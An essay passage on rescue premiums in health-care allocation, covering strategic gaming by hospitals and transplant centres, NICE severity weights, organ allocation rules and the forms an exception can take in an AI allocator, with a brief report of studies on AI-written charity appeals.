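Computer scientists study the first kind of exploitation, presenting a case as something it is not, under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting people, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and can then change his details. He changes them if acceptance is worth more to him than the money or effort required. For example, if a school favours children from homes with many books, parents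 can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

Hardt and colleagues define gaming as tactics that, "while not dishonest or against the rules", give someone an unintended advantage. A hospital may therefore be able to game a rescue premium without lying. Suppose the service intends the premium for patients with six months or less to live, and each £200,000 a hospital spends on extra tests and treatment makes a patient's prognosis look a month shorter. If the hospital will spend up to £600,000 to win the premium, patients with almost nine months to live will qualify.

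A company with a genuine rescue treatment can also exploit the premium by raising its price to the most the service will pay. If the company would have sold the treatment for £500,000, announcing w = 2.5 gives it a reason to charge £1 million. Part of a premium meant for people in danger then goes to the company. The patient gets nothing more, and the service loses another £500,000, which could have bought 25 QALYs through prevention.

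People may also take less care to prevent emergencies if they know that somebody will pay for the rescue. The economist James Buchanan called this the Samaritan's dilemma in 1975. His Samaritan prefers to help whatever the other person does, so the other person has less reason to make an effort. Suppose a mining company can spend £300,000 on roof supports that lower the chance of a £1 million rescue from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. The supports would save £500,000 in expected rescue costs and make the miners safer. But if the government always pays for rescues, the company can save £300,000 by leaving out the supports.

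The worry that predictable rescue encourages risk-taking is stronger for companies and public bodies than for patients. Few people would risk a fatal illness because treatment is free, since they would still have the illness. But a mining company's managers might neglect tunnel supports because the miners face the danger. The government can rescue trapped miners and make the company pay afterwards, which restores the company's reason to install supports without abandoning anybody.

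Buchanan suggested that a Samaritan might do better by handing the decision to an agent with strict instructions. An AI could be that agent, but the company would change its behaviour only if its managers believed that no minister would overrule the AI while miners were trapped.

### Prices near a published limit

NICE's limits for drugs give some idea of how sellers respond. When Charlton wrote, NICE would pay up to £50,000 per QALY for some treatments that extend life near its end, which is 2.5 times £20,000. The limit for very rare diseases was £100,000, or more if the health gain was large. Charlton lists two drugs, inotersen and volanesorsen, that cost £96,697 and £98,103 per QALY and each offered fewer than 10 QALYs. NICE provisionally rejected both, then approved them under schemes that made them more affordable.

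These figures are what we would expect if companies priced their drugs up to the limit, but two drugs are weak evidence. The estimates for another drug on the list, burosumab, ran from £113,000 to £150,000. A price just below the limit also doesn't show that anyone misrepresented anything, because a buyer who announces the most it will pay can expect offers close to that amount. Whether the premium was wasted depends on whether the company would have accepted less. If it would have abandoned a drug for a hundred patients rather than sell it at £30,000 per QALY, the higher limit bought those patients a treatment they would not otherwise have had.

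### What transplant centres did when the rules changed

Organ transplants offer better evidence of relabelling, since an urgent status moves a patient up the queue. Until March 2002, the United States allocated livers partly on subjective judgements of how ill each patient was. Snyder, in *Gaming the Liver Transplant System*, used the change to stricter rules to detect manipulation, and found that centres in highly competitive markets were more willing to misrepresent their patients' needs. Even so, the sickest patients in the most crowded markets seem to have received livers first.

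Scanlon, Hollenbeak and colleagues (2004; not the philosopher T. M. Scanlon) found a similar pattern for hearts in *Does competition for transplantable hearts encourage 'gaming' of the waiting list?* Centres that faced more competition listed more patients in the most urgent category. In 1999 the organ network narrowed the criteria for that category and required centres to verify a patient's status, as Perfusion Newswire's *New Policy Curbs Exaggeration of Heart Transplant Urgency* reports. Afterwards, the link with competition was no longer statistically significant. If the link had existed only because patients in competitive areas were sicker, the new rules should not have made much difference.

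A further reform in 2018 had more ambiguous results. It gave high priority to patients on an intra-aortic balloon pump, a temporary device that helps the heart, and lower priority to patients on long-term pumps. The share of waiting patients who relied on a balloon pump rose from 7.0 to 24.9 per cent. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) calls this "the device game". Balloon pumps can cause bleeding and reduce the blood supply to other organs, so using one to move a patient up the queue may harm the patient's health.

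However, some of the increase may have been medically justified. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compares high-urgency patients before and after the reform, excluding those on the most intensive form of life support. Use of balloon pumps rose from 12 to 42 per cent, while waiting time fell from 71 to 19 days and deaths on the waiting list from 19 to 7 per cent. A temporary pump makes more sense if a heart is likely to arrive in three weeks than in ten. The fall in deaths is harder to interpret, because moving healthier patients into the urgent categories would lower the death rate there even if nobody lived longer.

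The most suspicious cases involve patients whom the devices don't generally help. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* looked at people with certain inherited or structural heart conditions. Most joined the list at the fourth level of urgency but had reached the second by their transplant, apparently because doctors had given them balloon pumps. Their doctors might reply that rules based on devices had underrated these patients from the start, and that only a pump could correct the mistake.

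Doctors have a duty to argue for their own patients, so gaming is hard to distinguish from honest advocacy. A reasonable test is whether the doctor would have chosen the same treatment if it had no effect on the patient's place in the queue. Researchers can rarely determine this for one patient, but a sudden change in treatment across a group after the rules change suggests that the queue is influencing doctors' choices. OPTN's *Manipulation of the Organ Allocation System Waitlist Priority*, from the network that runs organ allocation in the United States, adds that doctors may feel compelled to escalate treatment because other centres do. If they refuse, their own patients may end up behind healthier ones. Doctors who escalate under this pressure deserve more sympathy than a hospital that invents symptoms for money, but their good motives do not help the patients who lose their places.

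The heart system also has formal exceptions, which resemble a rescue exception more closely. A centre can request a higher status for a patient by arguing that the case is as urgent as those that meet the criteria. The patient gets the status immediately, and a regional board reviews the request later. Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*, studied 8,269 patients whose centres had requested exceptions. Boards approved 96.9 per cent of the requests, but 2,087 patients had their transplant before the board had received the paperwork, and 115 of them had their requests denied afterwards. Without the exceptions, the hearts those 115 received could have gone first to some of 7,381 other candidates, 117 of whom died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks.

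Earlier studies found that patients with exceptions were less likely to die waiting than patients who met the ordinary criteria, which suggests that many were less urgent than their status implied. A high approval rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that most requests are justified. The late reviews also change the gaming condition, because nobody can take back a transplanted heart and the centre keeps the full benefit even if the board rejects the request. In the financial example, if the service can't recover the £600,000, gaming pays whenever 600,000 − qF is greater than c. If there is also no penalty, the risk of detection doesn't deter gaming.

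### Appeals that cost almost nothing

Gaming an exception includes writing a convincing application, which language models have made very easy. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* reports two experiments in which Americans read short posts for six cancer charities and could give away some or all of a 10-cent bonus. In the first, a post by GPT-4.5 attracted 14.2 per cent of the bonus on average, compared with 12.7 per cent for a post by someone trained in behavioural science. In the second, a post by the model attracted 13.3 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for a post by an ordinary person competing for a prize. Tailoring posts to readers' age, sex, politics and religion raised donations only in the second experiment.

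Those differences come to a fraction of a cent, and none of the human writers specialized in fundraising. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against professional canvassers. People chatted by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and detected no effect from either the canvassers or the AI.

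The AI was told to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, so an effective appeal need not centre on a suffering child. In related experiments on political attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and that inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were very poor at noticing when their partner had made things up.

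Those studies tested people rather than allocators, but some language models also gave more when they read a child's full life story. Anyone applying to such a model could try a thousand versions of a patient's story on a copy of it and submit the one that scored highest. Keeping the model secret would help only a little. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. The effect on donors faded, but an applicant would need it to last for only one decision.

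Low costs make even tiny advantages worth pursuing. If a better letter raises the chance of getting the premium by 1 in 1,000, it is worth £600 to the hospital. That wouldn't cover a professional who charges £2,000, but it would easily cover a language model. Honest applicants would have to use one too, or their patients would look less urgent than everyone else's. Eventually the allocator could learn very little from the letters about who was in danger.

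Until now, patients with eloquent relatives or friends in the press have had an advantage. Cheap writing help could give everyone else a good letter too, but that would make the process fairer only if the allocator had some other way to find out who needs help.

### Remedies and their cost to real emergencies

An obvious remedy is to review each request before granting the exception. In 2019 the United States introduced a national board that does this for liver exceptions, and Ahn and colleagues report that approvals fell with no effect on deaths on the waiting list. They recommend advance review for heart exceptions too. Only 1.1 per cent of their patients died or became too ill for a transplant before the regional boards received the requests, but this probably understates the risk of waiting for approval, because the patients already had the higher status and many received hearts during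 that time.

Even a short review is too slow for an ambulance service. In emergencies that last minutes, the allocator has to pay first and check later, with penalties large enough to make up for the delay. If the allocator can't recover the money and catches one false rescue in ten, and if gaming the exception costs nothing, the penalty has to be £6 million.

Large penalties can also deter honest applicants. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 5 per cent of genuine rescues and treat them as fraud. With a penalty of £5.4 million, a hospital's expected gain from an honest claim falls from £600,000 to £300,000, and a small hospital might not risk applying. If better checks let the service catch half of all false claims, it could cut the penalty to £600,000, and the honest hospital would expect to gain £540,000. Spending money on good reviewers therefore discourages fewer genuine claims than relying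 on large penalties.

The checks need not cover every case. Anagnostides and colleagues recommend random audits, with a penalty when a centre cannot justify a device on clinical grounds. Some evidence suggests that scrutiny works. American organ organisations may skip the queue if an organ would otherwise spoil. They did so for 2 per cent of kidneys in 2020 and 18 per cent in 2023. Across all organs, the rate fell from 20 per cent in 2024 to 9 per cent by early 2026, after federal officials began to investigate.

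Criteria based on clinical facts would make the quality of the letter irrelevant, but the facts have to be hard to change. Whether a patient has a balloon pump is a clinical fact, but a doctor can insert one in an afternoon. In Cardiovascular Business' *JACC study*, the physician William Parker and his colleagues argue that any system that ranks patients by their treatment will be open to manipulation, and recommend an objective score instead. A gradual scale would also help. If w rose steadily from 1 to 2.5 as a patient's remaining life shortened from twelve months to zero, making a prognosis look a month shorter would be worth £50,000, whereas with a sharp cut-off it could be worth £600,000.

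But stricter criteria burden people who really qualify. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proves that, for a broad class of costs, an institution can classify strategic applicants more accurately only by making it more expensive for qualified people to be accepted. In the earlier example, the service could keep out patients with more than six months to live by publishing a limit of three months. The premium would then go to the right patients, but a hospital whose patient really had five months left would have to spend £400,000 to make him look two months closer to death.

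Fixed criteria also miss unusual patients, so officials usually add exceptions. The 2018 heart allocation reform created more levels of urgency partly to reduce the need for exceptions, but the share of listings with one has since grown to about 30 to 40 per cent. A cap on rescue spending would limit the total loss from gaming, but each false claim paid would then leave less money for genuine rescues.

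### Gaming a strict maximizer

Setting w to 1 removes the gain from a false rescue label, but applicants can still exaggerate how much good they will do. At £20,000 per QALY, a hospital that claims 50 QALYs for a treatment that yields 20 can charge £1 million. The exaggeration gains the hospital £600,000, the same amount as the false label did, and is profitable under the same condition. A rescue premium makes exaggeration more tempting for rescues, because each invented QALY then earns up to £50,000.

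The other forms of exploitation also remain possible without rescue exceptions. A company can price its drug up to £20,000 per QALY as easily as up to £50,000. A maximizer that decides case by case will still rescue trapped miners when doing so is cheap enough, so the mining company may still neglect its roof. And the AI that outperformed professional canvassers did so by presenting facts about impact, which are the kind of evidence a maximizer uses.

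Measuring results afterwards helps, but people can game measurements as well. Regular evaluations of American transplant centres depend partly on whether transplanted organs survive for a year. Anagnostides and colleagues found that centres accepted and transplanted more hearts in May, just after a reporting deadline in April. The change was small, but it is what we would expect if centres put off risky operations until the next reporting period.

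Some claims about benefit are also harder to check than claims about danger. A second doctor can examine a patient who is said to have weeks to live. But if the prevention programme averts one death instead of the promised 2.5, counting deaths among its 10,000 members will rarely reveal the shortfall, because the number of deaths varies by more than that from year to year. A strict maximizer would be safe from false emergencies, but it would give the people who run prevention programmes a strong reason to overstate their results, with little risk of being caught.

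## Forms an exception can take in a working allocator

A health service could build in a rescue exception by multiplying the benefit of each rescue by a weight w, serving rescues before everything else, giving them their own budget, or letting a person overrule a maximizer. This choice partly determines how much welfare the service gives up for rescues, whether genuine or false.

Suppose an AI allocates £100 million a year. If it spends everything on prevention at £20,000 per QALY, it produces 5,000 QALYs. This year, 60 patients each need a £1 million treatment that would give them 20 QALYs. Another 20 patients each need a £1 million treatment that would give them only 10.

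| Form of exception | Patients treated | Total QALYs | QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Multiplier of 2.5 (ties go to the patient) | 60 | 3,200 | 1,800 |
| Priority tier | 80 | 2,400 | 2,600 |
| Ring-fenced 5 per cent | 5 | 4,850 | 150 |
| Human override for ten of the 60 | 10 | 4,700 | 300 |

The multiplier limits what the service loses on each rescue, because a £1 million treatment must yield at least 20 QALYs to pass, but it does not limit the number of rescues. If there were 100 patients like the first 60, the AI would spend the whole budget on them and lose 3,000 QALYs. The ring-fenced budget allows very poor value on each rescue but limits the total loss. Even if the £5 million achieved nothing, the service would lose only 250 QALYs. A priority tier limits neither the loss on each rescue nor the total loss.

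### A multiplier on benefits

With a multiplier, the AI counts each QALY from a rescue as w QALYs, counts all other QALYs at face value, and maximizes the total. This suits someone who thinks people in danger have a stronger moral claim, but that enough benefit to others can outweigh it. Whoever sets w and decides what counts as a rescue controls the exception.

In January 2022, NICE replaced its extra allowance for treatments near the end of life with multipliers based on severity. The multipliers depend on how many QALYs people with a condition can expect to lose under current care, compared with the general population of the same age and sex. *Technical Support Document 23* (Wailoo, 2024) gives the example of 20-year-olds who would normally live to 80 in full health, but whose illness halves their quality of life and kills them at 70. They can expect 25 QALYs instead of 60, which is an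 absolute shortfall of 35 QALYs and a proportional shortfall of 35/60, or 0.58. In real appraisals, NICE also discounts future QALYs by 3.5 per cent a year.

A treatment gets a weight of 1.2 if the absolute shortfall is at least 12 QALYs or the proportional shortfall is at least 0.85. The weight rises to 1.7 at 18 QALYs or 0.95. All other treatments get a weight of 1. These values were still in place in September 2026, when Wailoo updated the document.

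The patient in the £1 million example would lose nearly all her remaining QALYs without treatment, so she would qualify for a weight of 1.7. Her treatment would score 34, still less than prevention's 50. The prevention programme would get a weight of 1, because NICE uses the average shortfall of the whole patient group, and the average member stands to lose only 0.005 QALYs. The two or three people who will die without the programme hardly affect that average. NICE's severity weight therefore also favours concentrated risk. If a test could identify the people who will die without the programme, NICE could assess them as a separate group and give them a weight of 1.7 too.

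NICE chose the cut-offs so that the new weights would cost about as much as the old allowance. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, calculated that the new weights would have averaged 1.116 across 464 earlier decisions. They averaged 1.125 in the first 91 decisions that used them. This suggests the change worked as intended, but the comparison counts every decision equally, even though some drugs treat far more patients than others.

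The new weights also spread the extra value more widely. Of the 81 earlier decisions that met the end-of-life criteria, about 72 per cent would now get a weight of 1.2 and only about 20 per cent would get 1.7. About a quarter of the decisions that did not meet those criteria would now get more than 1. Sharp cut-offs are still a problem. For example, one lung cancer treatment would probably have qualified under the old rules but narrowly missed the new proportional cut-off.

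*NICE's new methods* criticizes multipliers for making special treatment routine. A multiplier can also become more generous without anyone changing it. In April 2026, NICE raised its standard limits to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY on the government's instructions. With a weight of 1.7, the most it can pay per QALY rose from £51,000 to £59,500. Charlton cites evidence that the health service can produce a QALY for between £5,000 and £15,000. If so, other patients lose about 4 to 12 QALYs for each one NICE buys at £59,500, and the real premium is much larger than 1.7.

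The public may want NICE to apply extra weight more often. The Office of Health Economics' *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* found that people considered conditions severe from a proportional shortfall of about 0.5, and that the value they placed on treatment levelled off at about 1.7 above a shortfall of 0.65. The drug industry's trade association founded the Office, so its support for broader exceptions deserves some caution. NICE's own public dialogue also recommended testing whether its weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7 match public values. If NICE lowered its cut-offs to match the survey, it would have to use smaller weights or displace more care.

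### A tier that comes first

An AI with a priority tier funds every qualifying rescue and then maximizes welfare with the remaining money. Of the four forms, this is the closest to Frick's refusal to add up small benefits, though he would let very large numbers override the patient's claim. Whoever writes the entry criteria has most of the control, because cost no longer keeps anyone out.

Britain's liver allocation system combines a priority tier with a maximizer. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), most livers from brain-dead adult donors go first to super-urgent patients, who will not live long without a transplant. Next come patients with a rare childhood liver cancer and those who also need certain other organs. Waiting time determines the order within each group, according to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*.

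Most patients are on the main list, where a Transplant Benefit Score estimates how much longer each would survive with the liver on offer than without a transplant. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The health service adopted this approach in 2018, after a simulation compared ranking patients by need, likely outcome and benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life.

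The super-urgent tier may sacrifice few years of life, because a patient who is about to die can gain a lot from a transplant. But ranking by urgency can also favor patients who are too ill to recover. Germany began ranking liver patients by urgency in 2006. *Benefit in liver transplantation* reports that the average urgency score for regular allocations then rose from 25 to 34, although patients who score above 30 are less likely to survive after a transplant. Overall survival fell, though other changes, such as a shortage of good donor livers, could have contributed. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* warns that such systems can lead to futile transplants unless they exclude patients who are very unlikely to survive. An AI with a priority tier should therefore require a minimum expected benefit.

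The loss a tier causes is easy to overlook when every liver goes to someone who needs it. To measure it, the health service would have to compare how much the super-urgent patient gained with how much the first patient on the main list would have gained from the same liver.

Patient groups have mainly criticized the score rather than the super-urgent tier. British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (March 2025) invited patients to contribute to a review of the scheme, which had received some positive responses but also raised concerns. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups asked for independent experts to check the calculation and for a clear public explanation of it. They also asked for the score to include quality of life and for a review of how much weight it gives to age.

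These are serious criticisms of a system meant to maximize benefit. The score looks only five years ahead, so a 25-year-old gets no credit for the decades she might live after that. If the score also ignores quality of life, an AI that maximized it would not be maximizing welfare, even without a rescue exception.

NHS Blood and Transplant has revised the score at least twice. According to its *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*, it updated the estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether patients without cancer were in hospital, even though this had been a statistically significant predictor. Whatever the reason, this removed a factor that doctors could influence by admitting a patient. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from SCR*, its statisticians were still helping to evaluate and make changes after the formal review in late 2025.

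### A separate budget

With a ring-fenced budget, the AI finds the best rescues it can buy for £5 million and the best other uses for the remaining £95 million. Whoever sets the budget controls the exception, and before the year begins, everyone can see the most it could cost.

A cap suits an exception meant to reassure people, since the first few rescues probably reassure them most. But with only £5 million to spend, the service would have to tell a sixth patient that it could treat her but had run out of money, and her story could undo the reassurance. The cap could also make a patient's chances depend on whether she fell ill in January or December.

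England's Cancer Drugs Fund shows how hard it can be to keep to a limit. The government set it up to pay for cancer drugs that the health service did not routinely fund, and gave it £200 million a year from 2011. The National Audit Office found that the fund's annual cost rose from £175 million in 2012–13 to £416 million in 2014–15. NHS England relaunched it in 2016 with tighter controls. An AI would keep to its limit more reliably only if ministers did not raise it whenever a sympathetic patient missed out.

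NICE's programme for very rare diseases restricts who can qualify instead of capping the total cost. Charlton found that the most common condition treated by its first 13 drugs affected about 250 people in the UK, and that one treatment was likely to go to a single patient a year. These small patient numbers keep the cost of each approval fairly low, but total spending still grows as companies develop more drugs.

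An official who is uncertain between moral theories might also divide the budget, giving each theory a share in proportion to her credence in it. If she maximizes expected choiceworthiness instead, she will use a multiplier rather than a divided budget.

### A person who can overrule the system

A human override leaves the AI maximizing welfare at w = 1, but lets an authorized person replace some of its choices. This suits an exception that rests on public authority, because somebody makes each decision and has to answer for it. But if the AI commits all £100 million in January, paying for a rescue in June would mean cancelling something, so the service has to keep a reserve. The size of the reserve also limits how often anyone can use the override.

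Australia leaves much of the decision to a committee that advises the government on which drugs to subsidize. Under its 2016 guidelines, the rule of rescue applies when four conditions hold: there is no alternative treatment in Australia, the disease is severe and likely to cause early death, very few patients have it, and the drug helps enough to count as a rescue. Solberg and colleagues quote the severity condition, under which the rule may have more influence when patients are closer to death or likely to die younger, though the guidelines do not specify how much more.

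That flexibility lets the committee consider facts that a formula would miss, but it also makes the size of the exception hard to check. The condition about patient numbers controls costs, but it is hard to defend as a moral reason, because a dying patient's claim is no weaker when thousands of others have the same disease.

American liver allocation uses overrides for a different purpose. The MELD formula ranks patients aged 12 and over by urgency, and a transplant programme can request an exception if it thinks the formula misstates a patient's urgency. A national board of transplant doctors and surgeons considers these requests, according to OPTN's *Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses*. But OPTN's *Ongoing Review of National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Diagnoses* notes that requests that meet standard criteria get automatic approval, without the board judging them.

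Exception scores also change with demand. HRSA's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026) updates the median scores at which patients receive transplants, which the system uses to set most exception scores. If everyone's scores rise, patients with exceptions can keep roughly the same place in the queue.

An override that corrects a mistaken forecast is different from one that makes a moral exception. If a doctor knows the £1 million treatment will give the patient 60 QALYs instead of 20, overruling the AI increases welfare. If she agrees the figure is 20 but thinks nobody should abandon the patient, overruling it loses 30 QALYs. Officials should record which kind of override they are making, because an AI that learned from their decisions might otherwise treat a moral exception as evidence about a drug, or a better forecast as evidence that w should be higher.

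People can also misuse an override or fail to use it. An official may accept every recommendation because disagreeing takes work, or intervene only when a patient appears on television. English law guards against such selective intervention by separating general rules from individual cases. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), the government argued that elected ministers should set NICE's standard threshold because it affects how much of the health budget goes to new treatments. Ministers still may not tell NICE what to recommend. According to the same document, the government laid the regulations before Parliament in March 2026.

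An AI allocator could work similarly. A minister would set w for everyone but could not order the AI to treat a particular patient, and an independent panel would handle cases the rule-makers had not anticipated. This would give the public control over the policy without giving well-connected patients a private route to treatment. The arrangement would work less well without consultation, and the government also proposed that NICE should not have to consult on changes that follow from a minister's direction.

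### Making the cost public

For each exception, a health service could publish the cost of the rescue, its expected benefit, what the money would otherwise have bought, and the rule or person that allowed it. For the patient whose rescue costs £1 million, the record would list 20 QALYs gained, 50 forgone and about 1.5 more expected deaths. Officials could later add the actual result and any evidence that their forecast had been wrong.

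The service should also calculate the QALYs lost to all its exceptions together, because good alternatives can run out. Suppose there are only enough prevention programmes at £20,000 per QALY to use £40 million, and the next best programmes cost £40,000 per QALY. The 60 rescues then displace 1,500 QALYs and produce 1,200, for a loss of 300. If officials compared each rescue separately with the best prevention programme, they would record a total loss of 1,800 QALYs. An AI could avoid this mistake by running the whole allocation again at w = 1 and publishing the difference.

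NICE cannot do this exactly because it does not know what its recommendations displace, but officials could still describe the trade-off more clearly. Parallel Parliament's *Medical Treatments* reproduces an answer in which a minister claims that the cost-neutral design prevents severity weights from reducing other patients' health benefits. That doesn't follow from cost neutrality. Even if the weights displace no more care than the old end-of-life premium did, that premium also displaced care.

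When NICE announced its higher threshold in 2026, it said it expected to approve three to five more medicines a year, but it did not estimate what other patients would lose. Edwards (2026) tried to fill this gap in *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25%*. She put the cost of the wider agreement on drug spending at about £3 billion and cited research suggesting that the same money could produce 618,000 QALYs through prevention, at about £4,900 per QALY. Her article is an opinion piece, and it may be hard to find £3 billion worth of prevention at that price, but it gives readers an alternative to compare with the new medicines.

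Outsiders also need enough data to check the official figures. Wailoo and colleagues could compare NICE's old and new rules only because they had access to confidential information, and four of the six authors worked for NICE. Wailoo has recommended that NICE keep a dataset of every severity estimate it accepts. A public allocator could let independent auditors examine confidential prices and patient records, then publish totals for groups large enough to protect patients' privacy.

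The records should cover refusals as well as rescues. With a 5 per cent budget, 55 of the 60 patients would each lose 20 QALYs, and the 20 patients with less to gain would each lose 10. Records that showed only the 150 QALYs lost through rescue would leave out the losses the cap had caused these patients. The service could report the largest individual loss beside the total, so that a contractualist could check the decision as easily as a utilitarian could.
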